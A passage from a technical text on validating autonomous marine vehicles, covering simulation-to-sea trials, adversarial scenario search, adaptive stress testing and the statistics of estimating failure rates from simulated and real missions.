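The researchers trained each learned method three times and evaluated it in ten runs per scenario, which is enough to show a large advantage but not to estimate a success rate precisely. Chance is unlikely to explain Sim2Sea's lead over the velocity-obstacle rewards in the port, but it could explain the ten-percentage-point lead over the COLREGs rewards along the coast. Sim2Sea also faced fewer unsafe headings at each step, on average, than the other methods, so it tended to avoid situations that left it little room to maneuver.

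For the sea trials, Cui and colleagues installed the policy, without further training, on a 17-ton unmanned vessel with twin jet engines. The vessel can reach 32 knots but travelled at a fixed 10 knots during the trials, and the policy chose a heading once a second. A qualified operator stayed in the cabin with live camera images and could take manual control at any time.

The vessel was in open water, but the coastlines and fixed obstacles were virtual, laid out in its computer as they were in the training simulator. The computer added real ships it detected through their AIS broadcasts. This is a sensible intermediate step because the real hull, engines, currents and delays all affect the steering, but running into a virtual breakwater does no damage.

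The trials did not test whether the vessel could detect a breakwater with its own sensors, because the computer already had the exact position. They also did not test how the policy would do in an unfamiliar port, because it had trained with the same coastlines and fixed obstacles. The fixed speed removed another difficulty. At 32 knots, the vessel would cover about 16 metres between decisions, compared with 5 metres at 10 knots, and it would respond differently to its steering.

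Cui and colleagues report that the full system steered smoothly to its goal without a collision. They also tested two reduced versions on the vessel. The version trained without domain randomisation swung rapidly from side to side, which they attribute to its dependence on the simulator's idealised motion. The version without a memory of past observations manoeuvred erratically and collided, even though it had the mask meant to block dangerous headings.

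These failures are the study's best evidence that the remedies matter outside the simulator, because the reduced versions had to steer the same vessel around the same virtual coast. The paper shows the vessel's tracks but doesn't report a success rate for the sea trials or how often the operator had to step in, so the 93 and 90 percent are still only simulated results. A stronger current during one of the runs could also explain part of the difference between the tracks.

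The same arrangement would test only part of the minefield task. An AUV could cross an empty bay while its computer placed virtual mines in its path, and engineers would find out whether the learned rules can steer the real vehicle through the gaps. They would need to put real objects in the water to find out whether its sonar detects mines in time.

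## Searching the simulator for the cases where the rules fail

If engineers scatter virtual mines at random in an empty bay, they will learn little from most runs, because a vessel with good rules gets through most random fields. The 1992 minefield rules succeeded 96 times in 100, and failures become rarer as the rules improve. A weakness that appears in one field out of 100,000 takes 100,000 runs on average to find, which is 35 days of computing at the speed of the port simulator ASVSim. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), of NASA's Ames Research Center, point out that random sampling has difficulty covering even a small fraction of the situations that a learning system can get into, especially on long missions or with several vehicles.

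Engineers can instead reverse the learning process. They hold the rules fixed and let an algorithm revise the scenarios, giving the highest scores to those in which the vehicle does badly.

### Breeding faults

The Navy group tried this early on, in Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong's *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms* (1993). They used the kind of algorithm that had bred the minefield rules to breed combinations of faults. The program tried each combination on a vehicle's controller in a simulator and searched for those that made the controller do something noteworthy. The researchers looked for both the smallest set of faults that degrades the vehicle's performance and the largest set that the controller tolerates without a significant loss.

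Suppose a vehicle has 20 possible faults, each either present or absent. They form more than a million combinations, but only 20 single faults and 190 pairs. If the genetic algorithm finds three faults that together ruin the mission, engineers can test each fault alone and each pair to see whether a smaller set would also ruin it. Without that check, they can't rule out a smaller set that the algorithm missed.

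The largest tolerated set is easier to misread. A vehicle that copes with ten faults may still fail with just one of them, because faults can cancel each other out. For example, a speed sensor that reads too high makes the vehicle slow down, which may save it when half its sonar cells are dead.

This kind of search also needs a graded score, because recording only success or failure doesn't show which successes were close calls. In the minefield, the score could be the vehicle's closest distance to a mine. If the vehicle passed a mine with two units to spare, the algorithm could keep that minefield, shift a few mines and run the mission again.

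### Searching for the edge of failure

A search that rewards only collisions can easily return many near-identical ones. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built its Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to look for *performance boundaries*, places where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the outcome. Test ranges can run only a few live tests, so there is little point in using one on a scenario whose outcome is already certain.

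Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, tried the tool on a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle had to cross a two-kilometre area to a goal and then reach a separate recovery point before its battery ran out. The area contained three square obstacles, each 400 metres on a side. The vehicle's software was deliberately simple. It headed for the recovery point as soon as the estimated remaining distance exceeded what the battery allowed.

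The engineers first define the *scenario space*, which contains everything that may vary. Here it consisted of the east and north positions of the three obstacles, so six numbers described a scenario. Trying just ten values of each number would take a million missions, or 114 years on one computer at an hour per mission.

They also define the scores. Reaching the goal counted as mission success and reaching the recovery point as safety success, which gives four possible outcomes. The minefield simulator didn't separate the two, and counted a vehicle that turned back as lost. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) builds the two verdicts from a *score tree*. The bottom of the tree holds measurements such as the distance to a waypoint. A threshold turns each measurement into a pass or a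 fail, and the mission succeeds only if the vehicle passes on every objective. Safety likewise requires a pass on obstacles, no-go areas and recovery. More measurements can reveal more kinds of change, but the search then explores each one less thoroughly.

The tool then runs some scenarios and fits a *surrogate model* to the results. This model quickly predicts the scores of untried scenarios from those of similar ones. The 2017 version used Gaussian process regression, which also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The uncertainty grows the more a scenario differs from those the tool has already run.

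For the next runs, the tool prioritises scenarios where the predicted score changes steeply and is uncertain because few earlier runs lie nearby. It refits the model after each round. It uses both criteria because selecting for steepness alone would keep the runs near the first boundary found, while selecting for uncertainty alone would spread them evenly over the whole space. The later version estimates steepness from how much the results of neighbouring scenarios vary.

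The search would be simple with a single obstacle that moves along a line. Suppose the vehicle gets past when the obstacle is at 300 metres and fails when it is at 700. The tool could try 500, see whether the vehicle gets past, and keep halving the gap. Seven runs would locate the boundary between success and failure to within about three metres. In six dimensions, the boundary is a surface that can fold and split into separate pieces, so mapping it takes far more runs.

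At the end, the tool groups the scenarios by outcome and picks out pairs that are very similar but ended differently. In one pair from the 2019 paper, a shift of 0.01 in one obstacle's position changes the outcome. The vehicle collides in a narrow channel in one scenario, while in the other it avoids the collision and goes to the recovery point because the way round would take too much fuel. An engineer can replay the two missions side by side and look for the first moment the vehicle acts differently. This should be especially useful with a neural network, because its weights do not show the reason for a move.

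However, a scenario near a boundary is not necessarily likely or important. If the vehicle fails throughout a quarter of the space for one obvious reason, the pairs only trace the edge of that region. The search can also miss a small pocket of failures inside a region that looks safe, because the neighbouring results give no sign of it.

### When the same scenario ends differently

Under water, the same scenario can end differently from run to run because of random currents and errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position. The original method assumed that a scenario always ends the same way. To see how much the currents and errors matter, Mullins and colleagues generated 40,000 scenarios and ran each one ten times. They varied the start time and the latitude and longitude of both an obstacle and a no-go area. The vehicle could detect the obstacle with its sonar but could rely only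 on its estimated position to avoid the no-go area. In three runs of one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely once, failed only the mission once and failed only the safety requirements once.

Running 400,000 missions takes a lot of computing, but ten runs give little evidence about any one scenario. If a scenario ends in failure one time in 20, ten runs will show no failures about 60 percent of the time.

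The researchers then built artificial functions that imitated the simulation's outputs and whose boundaries they could blur by any amount. Exactly on a boundary, a run had an even chance of giving the outcome from the other side, and the chance fell with distance. They compared RAPT's search with a Sobol design, a standard way to spread samples evenly. With little blur, the search found the boundaries more precisely. Its advantage shrank as the blur widened, and at a standard deviation of 0.35 the search did no better than the Sobol design. The whole space was apparently one unit across, so that blur covered practically all of it. An engineer can expect a search to lose its value when chance largely determines the outcomes, though 0.35 shouldn't be taken as a limit for real vehicles.

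Mullins and colleagues got more stable boundaries by grouping the runs by measurements, such as the closest distance to a waypoint, instead of by pass or fail. These boundaries stayed in place even when the simulated vehicle's position drifted so much that it kept missing its target, because its decisions had hardly changed. A developer can therefore use them to tell poor navigation from poor decisions. They don't show that the vehicle is safe, since drift can carry it into a minefield even when its decisions are sound.

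Mullins (2018) reports in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* that naval test facilities used RAPT and that it helped prepare field tests with a real underwater vehicle at Keyport.

### The most likely way to fail

RAPT fixes a scenario's settings before the mission starts, but many failures develop during the mission, through a badly timed gust or a late sonar reading. In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning program chooses the next disturbance at every step, much as a steering policy chooses the next turn, and is rewarded for making the tested system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, present it as a way to find likely failures with reinforcement learning. An early application tested a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft.

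The word "likely" distinguishes the method from an ordinary search for failures. A program that controls the weather can sink almost any vessel if it may use gusts that no sea has ever produced. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* (2020) makes a similar point about cars: no car can avoid every possible accident, so the most likely failures are more useful to find than just any failure. The objective, in the form given by Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, is to choose the disturbances x₀, x₁, …, x_(T−1) that maximise

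Pr(x₀ | s₀) × Pr(x₁ | s₁) × … × Pr(x_(T−1) | s_(T−1)), provided that s_T is a failure

Here s is the state of the simulated world at each step, T is the last step, and Pr(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s.

Suppose a mission has four steps, with a 10 percent chance of a strong gust at each. One way to wreck the vessel is to hit it with gusts at all four steps, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. Another is to hit it with a single gust just as it passes a pier, with calm at the other three steps, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 0.073. The second sequence is 729 times as likely, so the search should rank it higher.

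In practice the program adds up logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, which gives the same ranking. The usual reward is:

- log Pr(x | s) at every step before the end, which is close to zero for common disturbances and strongly negative for rare ones
- a fixed reward of zero or more if the episode ends in a failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the distance by which the failure was missed

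The last term works like the partial credit in the minefield payoff: a near miss scores better than a wide one.

The search ranks failures using probabilities that the engineers supply, so if they treat gusts as independent when gusts come in groups, it will rank the failures wrongly. The most likely single path to failure can also be a small part of the total risk. One path might have a probability of one in a million, while 10,000 slightly different paths to another kind of failure have one in ten million each, which add up to one in a thousand. Estimating how often failures occur therefore takes other methods.

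### Turning a collision rule into a number

The distance between vessels is a natural score for collisions, but the COLREGs also specify what a vessel must do and when. For example, when two power-driven vessels meet head-on, each must turn to starboard so that they pass port side to port side. The turn must be early and large enough for the other crew to notice.

*Temporal logic* is a notation for requirements of this kind, with operators such as "always" and "eventually, within 60 seconds". One version, signal temporal logic, also gives each run a number called its *robustness*, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run violates it.

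Suppose engineers require a turn of at least 15 degrees to starboard within 60 seconds and a separation of at least 200 metres throughout. The COLREGs contain neither figure, so the engineers have to choose them. If ψ is the vessel's turn to starboard so far, in degrees, and D is its distance from the other ship, in metres, the robustness is the smaller of these two values:

- the largest value of (ψ − 15) / 15 during the first 60 seconds
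- the smallest value of (D − 200) / 200 during the whole encounter

"Eventually" becomes a maximum because one moment can satisfy it, and "always" becomes a minimum because one moment can break it. The divisions put degrees and metres on a common scale. A vessel that turns 18 degrees and passes at 260 metres gets 0.2 for the turn and 0.3 for the distance, so its robustness is the smaller value, 0.2. If it turns only 12 degrees in another scenario, its robustness is −0.2, which is a violation even though it passes at the same safe distance.

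A search can vary the other ship's course and speed to make this number as small as possible. A drop from 0.2 to 0.05 shows that the search is getting closer to a violation, which a pass-or-fail result would not show. *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers* (2021) applies temporal logic to robots whose controllers or surroundings are black boxes, so engineers cannot rely on a formal proof.

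The search results are only as reliable as the translation of the rules into formulas. The head-on rule covers ships that meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses, and a formula has to define "nearly opposite" by a specific angle. A search may then report violations that exist only because the other ship was half a degree inside that limit. What counts as early action also depends on the traffic and the size of the vessels, so a single threshold of 60 seconds will be wrong in some cases.

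### Steering other ships into trouble

Sitorus and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on a ship's collision-avoidance system. The tests ran in a *co-simulation*, in which separate programs for the hull, engine, rudder and other parts exchange data without revealing how they work, so a manufacturer can have its system tested without handing over the code.

A learning program directed two target ships by giving each up to five waypoints. It chose a new waypoint whenever the ship came within 300 metres of the previous one. Each new waypoint could change the ship's direction by at most 30 degrees and had to make some progress toward its destination. The program did not control the rudders because, in earlier work, direct control had tended to produce erratic ships that kept steering at the tested one.

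The researchers trained the program on 100 traffic situations, and it then caused a collision in 68 of them. The average over five training runs was 66.8 percent. Each run took about 5.4 days on 64 processor cores, or about 8,300 core-hours. A version without a memory of past observations averaged 65.2 percent, but its results ranged from 58 to 71 percent, too widely for five runs to show whether the memory helped.

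The tested system had a known weakness, which was that it responded only to the most threatening ship at any moment, by going to half throttle and turning to starboard by a fixed angle. The study is therefore good evidence that the method can find this kind of weakness, but much weaker evidence of how often such a system would collide in real traffic. The program earned rewards for smooth courses but also for aiming the target ships at the tested one, so it searched more for plausible attacks than for the most likely accidents. Some of the 68 collisions may have been unavoidable for any system. The researchers also scored the program on the same 100 situations it had trained on, and did not report how many collisions random waypoints would have caused.

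That last comparison can be sobering. Nylænder, Arrieta and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels*, tested three versions of a genetic search against random search. The task was to shift the waypoints on a vessel's own route as little as possible while disturbing its path as much as possible. Every method got 10,000 simulated trips per run and 30 runs per vessel:

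| Simulated vessel | Genetic search compared with random search |
|---|---|
| Mariner, a tanker | All three versions better |
| Remus100, an underwater vehicle | Two versions better, one worse |
| Nspauv, an underwater vehicle | No significant difference |

The version that lost to random search had started only from slight changes to the original route. Nylænder and colleagues don't settle why the results differ between vessels, so a developer can't tell beforehand whether an elaborate search will beat a random one. Running both takes little extra effort and shows which works better.

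Their measure of disturbance is also flawed. It divides the length of the path the vessel travelled by the distance between the *original* waypoints, so moving the waypoints further apart raises the score even if the vessel follows the new route perfectly. They sensibly checked for unstable motion and missed waypoints separately, because a search will exploit an error in its score just as a learner does.

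### Fixed sets of encounters

Many researchers test collision avoidance on the 22 Imazu encounters, a standard set of dangerous meetings with one to three other ships. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation*, use them as the benchmark for a simulator that models bad weather and shallow water. Their reported results come from one encounter, in which a container ship off Los Angeles meets one ship crossing its path and another approaching head-on.

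Patil and colleagues ran the encounter in three levels of weather. The container ship passed the head-on ship at 701 metres in ideal conditions and at 1,137 metres in severe conditions. The distance grew because rain and fog made the radar's estimates so unreliable that the avoidance system kept switching on too early. The ship's largest change of heading also grew, from 31.5 to 55 degrees. They warn that such unnecessary manoeuvres may become hazardous in heavy traffic. A search that minimised the passing distance would have moved away from the severe weather, where the system behaved worst.

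Testing all 22 encounters in three levels of weather takes only 66 runs, so a developer can easily repeat the fixed set after every change to the software. Two developers can also compare their systems on the same tests. But a developer can tune a system until it passes all 22 encounters and still know little about how it would handle a 23rd. In the encounter that Patil and colleagues ran, the other ships also followed preset courses and speeds, so it could not show how the system copes with a ship that unexpectedly changes course or speed.

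Because a search adapts to the system it tests, it can find weaknesses that nobody thought to list, but its results are hard to compare across systems. If it causes more collisions with one system than with another, the first system may be worse, or the search may be better at finding that system's weaknesses. Saving the failures as a new fixed set of tests solves only part of the problem. According to *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025), scenario libraries built against one system often work badly on systems with a different design or behaviour. It makes sense to use the fixed set to compare systems and to catch old errors that return, and to run a new search for each system.

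### What a search establishes

A failure found by a search proves that the rules have a weakness in the simulator, and anyone with the same program and settings can replay it. It is still a hypothesis that the vessel would fail in the same way at sea. Some of these hypotheses will be wrong, because searches, like learning algorithms, tend to exploit errors in the simulator.

Engineers can rule out many false alarms without going to sea. They can check whether the scenario is physically possible, and whether the failure still occurs with a shorter time step or a small change in the obstacle's position. A failure that disappears when the time step is halved probably comes from the simulation program. Engineers can test the remaining failures in a more detailed simulator or a hardware-in-the-loop test, and consider the most worrying ones for a trial at sea.

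A search that finds no failure proves much less than one that finds a failure. Sitorus and colleagues compared three learning methods, and in a traffic situation where the tested ship was much faster than the other two ships, two of the methods found no collision. The third found one by sending a target ship on a much wider course followed by a sharp turn. In two other situations, none of the methods found a collision. The researchers explained that the target ships there were too slow, too far away or on the wrong courses to intercept the tested ship. This explanation is better evidence of safety in those two situations than the failed searches are.

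In their overview of the field, Sitorus and colleagues count a system as safe if a limited search finds no failure or if the estimated probability of failure is low enough. The first condition seems too lenient, because any system can pass a weak enough search. One way to test the search is to plant a known weakness, for instance by making the rules ignore one sonar cell, and see whether the search finds it. If it does, finding no other weaknesses of that kind is slightly stronger evidence that there are none.

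### Training on the failures

Marshall and Trifonov used genetic algorithms to find hidden damage scenarios in a testbed of a naval ship's subsystem, then used another genetic algorithm to improve the subsystem's design. Developers usually repair a learned policy by mixing the scenarios it failed into its training episodes and continuing training.

The learner may ignore found failures if they are too rare in training, as it may any rare condition, but the policy may get worse at ordinary missions if they make up most of the episodes. Training should exclude scenarios in which no action could have prevented the collision, because the learner can't learn anything when every choice scores equally badly.

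After retraining, the same search is no longer an independent test, because the policy has learned to pass it. Suppose the policy has 50 weaknesses and the search can find 30 of them. If training repairs all 30, the search will find no failures, although 20 weaknesses remain.

A search trained against an old version of a system can make a new version look safer than it is. When Sitorus and colleagues changed the tested system so that it turned to port instead of starboard, their trained program caused collisions in only 19 percent of the situations, down from 68 percent. If a developer had made this change as a repair, it would have looked very successful. The researchers then trained the program further against both versions, and its success rate rose to 55 percent. Most of the apparent improvement had arisen because the program hadn't been trained against the new behaviour. An opponent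 who watches the vessel could adapt in the same way.

Developers therefore need to retrain the search after each repair. They should also replay the old failures and run fresh random episodes to see whether ordinary performance has suffered. For the final test, they need a different kind of search, perhaps with another algorithm and wider settings, whose findings they have never used for training. If they then train on the failures it finds, they will need another one.

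## What a number of simulated successes proves

A search for failures shows how the rules can fail, but not how often. To estimate the failure rate, engineers run the rules in randomly drawn episodes and count the successes. Schultz and Grefenstette's minefield rules reached the goal in 96 percent of such episodes. That figure could be wrong because the sample was small or because the simulated minefields differ from real ones. Running more simulated episodes would reduce only the error from the small sample.

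### What the sample size allows

If a rule set succeeds in 96 of 100 episodes, its true success rate, the share it would reach over endlessly many episodes of the same kind, may be somewhat higher or lower. A *confidence interval* is a range of true rates that fit the result. Here the exact 95 percent interval runs from roughly 90 to 99 percent. If the true rate were about 90 percent, a result of 96 or better would come up only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were about 99 percent, a result of 96 or worse would be equally rare. The "95 percent" means that at least 95 percent of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

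The published 96 percent is an average over ten training runs. If each run's final rule set had its own 100 test episodes, the average covers 1,000 episodes and the interval narrows to about 95 to 97 percent. But this interval applies to the average of the ten rule sets, not to the single rule set a vehicle carries.

Small differences between results need the same caution. The rules scored 96 percent among fixed mines and 91 percent among drifting ones. If each figure came from 100 episodes, chance alone would produce a gap of five points or more about one time in five, so the drifting mines may have made no difference. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, calculates that about 356 trials of each policy are needed for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one.

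When no trial fails, the calculation is simple. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that the test does not rule out with 95 percent confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
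| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Cui and colleagues ran each trained policy ten times per scenario. Even if all ten runs succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in four. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,740 if one fails. The port simulator ASVSim takes about 25 hours to run 3,000 episodes. At sea, 3,000 one-hour missions would take 125 days without a pause.

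Papers differ in how they calculate such limits. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* gives a success rate of at least 83.2 percent, while the formula above gives 86. The survey uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end, whereas the formula allows the full 5 percent at the lower end.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent. A simulator can easily ensure this by drawing every episode afresh, but real trials often share a setup or an operator. Ten missions on each of ten days make 100 trials, but if each day's weather decides the outcome of all ten missions, they count as only ten. Even with no failures, the true failure rate could then be as high as 26 percent, instead of 3.

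### The luck of the winner

Luck can inflate the winning rule set's score. Suppose 100 rule sets each truly succeed 80 percent of the time, and each gets 20 episodes, as in SAMUEL. The chance that a given rule set succeeds in all 20 is 0.8^20, or about 1.15 percent. The chance that none of the 100 does so is 0.9885^100, or about 31 percent, so there is a 69 percent chance of at least one perfect score. The best score is almost certain to be 19 or 20.

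The formula applies to a rule set chosen before the test, but here the engineer chose the winner because of its test results. Someone who saw only the winner's 20 successes might misapply the formula and conclude that its true success rate is at least 86 percent. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing this effect as the *optimizer's curse*.

The remedy is to run the winner again on episodes that weren't used to choose it. In the example, its score would fall back to about 80 percent. Schultz and Grefenstette did this in their regular tests. For the fields with more mines or drifting mines, however, they used the best rule set of the whole experiment, and their paper doesn't explain how they identified it. If they chose it by its test score, that score probably overstates how often it succeeds. When ten rule sets all truly succeed 92 percent of the time,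 the best will typically score about 96 percent in a test of 100 episodes. The results in the altered fields don't have this problem as long as nobody used them to choose the rule set.

Testing on new episodes does not correct the simulator's own errors. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show how large the resulting mistake can be, using the example of assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built artificial data in which no assignment could do better than a random one. They then followed the procedure of an earlier study, using a model fitted to past data both to choose assignments and to predict how well those assignments would work. The predicted employment gains were around 60 percent, although the true gain was zero.

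A common defence is to split the data and fit one model to make the choices and another to evaluate them. Bastani and colleagues prove that this isn't enough. Separate data remove the errors that arise by chance, but two models of the same kind can share the same bias. If both overrate a city for the same group of people, the evaluation repeats the mistake made in the choice. For the same reason, a second simulator is a weak check on the first if both leave out the same effect, such as currents that differ between bow and stern.

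Bastani and colleagues favour estimates from recorded real outcomes. These estimates count only the cases where the recorded decision matches the one the new policy would have made. This works for a single decision with a few options, but when a vehicle has 117 possible moves at every step, its choices would hardly ever match a recorded mission from start to finish.

### A different mix of minefields

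The minefield results show how far a precise figure can be from the right one. The learned rules succeeded in 96 percent of fields with 25 mines and 46 percent of fields with 50. Suppose that a share q of the real fields contain 50 mines and the rest 25, and that the simulator is right about both. The expected success rate, in percent, is then

96 × (1 − q) + 46 × q = 96 − 50q

If one real field in five is dense, q is 0.2 and the expected success rate is 86 percent. A million more episodes with 25 mines would measure the simulated rate to within a small fraction of a point, but that rate would still be about ten points too high as a forecast for the sea. The 86 percent is also below the interval of 90 to 99 percent, which accounts only for chance in which episodes were drawn. The expected rate falls below that interval once more than about one real field in eight is dense.

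Simulated episodes provide no estimate of q. If a survey of 25 real minefields found five dense ones, the exact interval for q would run from 7 to 41 percent, so the expected success rate could be anywhere from about 76 to 93 percent. Narrowing this range would require surveying more minefields rather than simulating more episodes.

### How small errors add up

A simulator can also be slightly wrong at every step. Engineers can measure the error at a step by its *total variation*, the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any event at that step. If the simulated sonar misses a mine 5.0 percent of the time and the real one misses 5.1 percent, the probabilities of a miss differ by 0.001. If the total variation is at most e, no event's probability at that step is off by more than e.

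To see what this does to a whole mission, imagine a simulated mission and a real one that start in the same state and follow the same rules:

1. At each step, it is possible to pair the random outcomes of the two missions so that both go the same way with a probability of at least 1 − e.
2. As long as the missions have stayed together, the rules receive the same readings and make the same move, so step 1 applies again.
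3. The missions therefore stay together for all T steps with a probability of at least (1 − e)^T.
4. Missions that never separate end in the same way, so the two failure probabilities can differ by at most 1 − (1 − e)^T, which is never more than T × e.

With e = 0.001 and T = 200, the simple product is 0.2 and the more exact expression is 0.18. Using the more exact value, rules that fail in 4 percent of simulated missions could fail in up to 22 percent of real ones.

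Rules that never fail in the simulator can still fail in real missions if the simulator omits something rare and fatal. Suppose it leaves out a freak wave that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking at each step and always sinks the vehicle. The rules would then lose the vehicle in 18 percent of real missions of 200 steps.

Researchers call results of this kind the *simulation lemma*. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a version, going back to Kearns and Singh (2002), that averages the simulator's error over the situations the policy gets into. A simulator can therefore be badly wrong about storms without affecting the result for a vessel that stays in harbour when one is coming.

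The usual form of the lemma overstates the error on long missions. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) explains that the errors it adds up can exceed a total probability of 1. The simple product T × e has the same flaw. Over 2,000 steps it equals 2, which would change the failure rate by 200 percentage points, while the more exact expression gives 86. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes the tighter result as a sign that further progress has to come from training simulators differently, because better analysis can add little more.

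Even the exact expression is pessimistic for most vessels, because it allows for the possibility that every separation between the simulated and real runs turns a success into a failure. A vessel that drifts half a metre further than the simulator predicted will usually correct its course and still arrive.

Total variation can also be large when two motions differ only slightly. If the simulated vehicle always moves 5.00 metres and the real one always moves 5.01, they never match, so e is 1 and the calculation is useless. Engineers would have to treat nearby positions as the same and then show that the rules also treat them as the same. Confirming by measurement that e is below 0.001 would take thousands of recorded steps in each kind of situation, for the same reason that it takes 3,000 trials to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

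### Estimating rare failures

Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, point out that if a near-collision occurs in one encounter out of a billion, engineers have to simulate billions of encounters to estimate its frequency. *Importance sampling* reduces the number. Engineers make dangerous episodes more common in the simulator than they are in reality, then give each one less weight in the count. The estimated failure rate, adapted from the formula in Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, is

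(1 / n) × Σ F(x) × p(x) / p′(x)

The sum runs over the n simulated episodes. F(x) is 1 if episode x ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is the episode's real probability, and p′(x) is its probability in the altered simulator.

Suppose a dangerous cross-current occurs in one real mission out of 10,000, and the rules fail in half of the missions with this current and in no others. The true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, so 10,000 ordinary simulated missions would probably contain no failures. The engineers put the current into half of the simulated missions. Out of 1,000 missions, about 500 have the current and 250 fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 20,000. The estimate is typically off by about 5 percent of its value. Ordinary sampling would need nearly seven million missions for the same precision.

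The method depends on the engineers knowing which conditions are dangerous. If they make one kind of current more common but another kind causes most of the failures, the altered simulator may never produce those failures, and the estimate will be far too low. Katz and colleagues describe the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the altered probabilities over several rounds.

The weights also include the real probability p(x), which can't be checked in the simulator. If the current actually occurs in one mission out of 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. Adaptive stress testing has the same weakness.

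### Where the probabilities come from

Katz and colleagues describe the *encounter models* that aviation engineers used to test systems that warn pilots of an impending collision and tell them whether to climb or descend. These models give the probabilities of how two aircraft behave when they come close, which engineers took from recorded traffic. Models from the 1980s onward relied mainly on radar data. Engineers later rebuilt them from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

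They first searched the tracks for encounters and extracted variables such as altitude and speed. Then they fitted two linked probability models, one that draws the starting situation of an encounter and one that draws each aircraft's next movements from its current ones. The models preserve the relationships between variables. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, so a simulator that drew altitude and speed separately would produce many encounters that never happen. When air traffic controllers are in contact with both aircraft, the models also draw the two flight paths together, because the controllers' instructions connect them.

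Engineers can use such a model to estimate how often two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, with and without the warning system. Katz and colleagues report an estimate that TCAS, the older of the two systems they describe, cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 if both have it and respond to its advice. Pilots do not always follow that advice. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, the pilots of one aircraft followed a controller's instruction that contradicted the system's advice, and the two aircraft collided.

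The developers of the newer system, ACAS Xa, also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft, partly to check and update their simulation tools. A later trial, in which the system flew in ordinary operations across the United States for nine months, revealed further changes it needed. Tests on this scale are too small to measure a failure rate of one in a billion, but they can reveal errors in the simulation that produced the estimate.

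A comparable record for hostile waters would have to cover several things:

- **Traffic:** the tracks of all vessels in the area. AIS archives are a start, but they have gaps.
- **Conditions:** years of measurements of wind, waves, currents and sonar performance at the same places and times, so that the simulator can reproduce how they occur together.
- **Mines:** the surveyed positions and depths of mines that somebody laid to stop vessels, along with real sonar recordings of them.
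- **Attacks and jamming:** what opponents did when similar vessels came near, including the passages on which nothing happened. A list of attacks alone doesn't show how often a passage leads to one.

The last two would be hard to collect for hostile waters. Autonomous vessels rarely pass through defended minefields, and an owner who loses one there may never find out what happened to it. By contrast, the radar record for jet airliners is large and fairly complete, because they fly more than 75 million hours a year and most of their encounters harm nobody.

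Katz and colleagues write that engineers have to rely on expert knowledge when a new type of aircraft has too little data. A navy can do the same for minefields, but it should then present the resulting failure rate as an expert's judgement, however many simulated episodes went into the calculation.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Real missions can do more than check a simulator. If engineers repeat each real mission in the simulator under the same conditions, the pairs show how the two kinds of result are related, and a few pairs can correct a large number of simulated runs. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use an estimate of this form:

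real average + β × (average of the extra simulated runs − simulated average of the paired missions)

Suppose a vehicle succeeds in 40 of 50 real missions, or 80 percent. In the simulator, the same 50 missions succeed 90 percent of the time, while a large number of extra missions succeed 84 percent of the time. The 50 real missions were apparently easier than average. With β = 1, the corrected estimate is 80 + (84 − 90) = 74 percent. The simulator's success rate for those 50 missions was ten points too high, but this does not distort the estimate, because the correction uses only the difference between the simulator's two averages.

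The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the real and simulated results of the paired missions. It is 1 if the real results rise and fall exactly in line with the simulated ones, and 0 if there is no such tendency. Let n be the number of pairs and k the number of extra simulated runs. The best choice of β multiplies the variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would scatter if the engineers repeated the whole exercise, by

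1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)

As k grows, k / (k + n) approaches 1 and the factor approaches 1 − ρ², so extra simulation cannot lower the factor below that limit. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 0.75, so 75 paired missions are as informative as 100 real missions alone. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 0.19, so 19 paired missions are enough.

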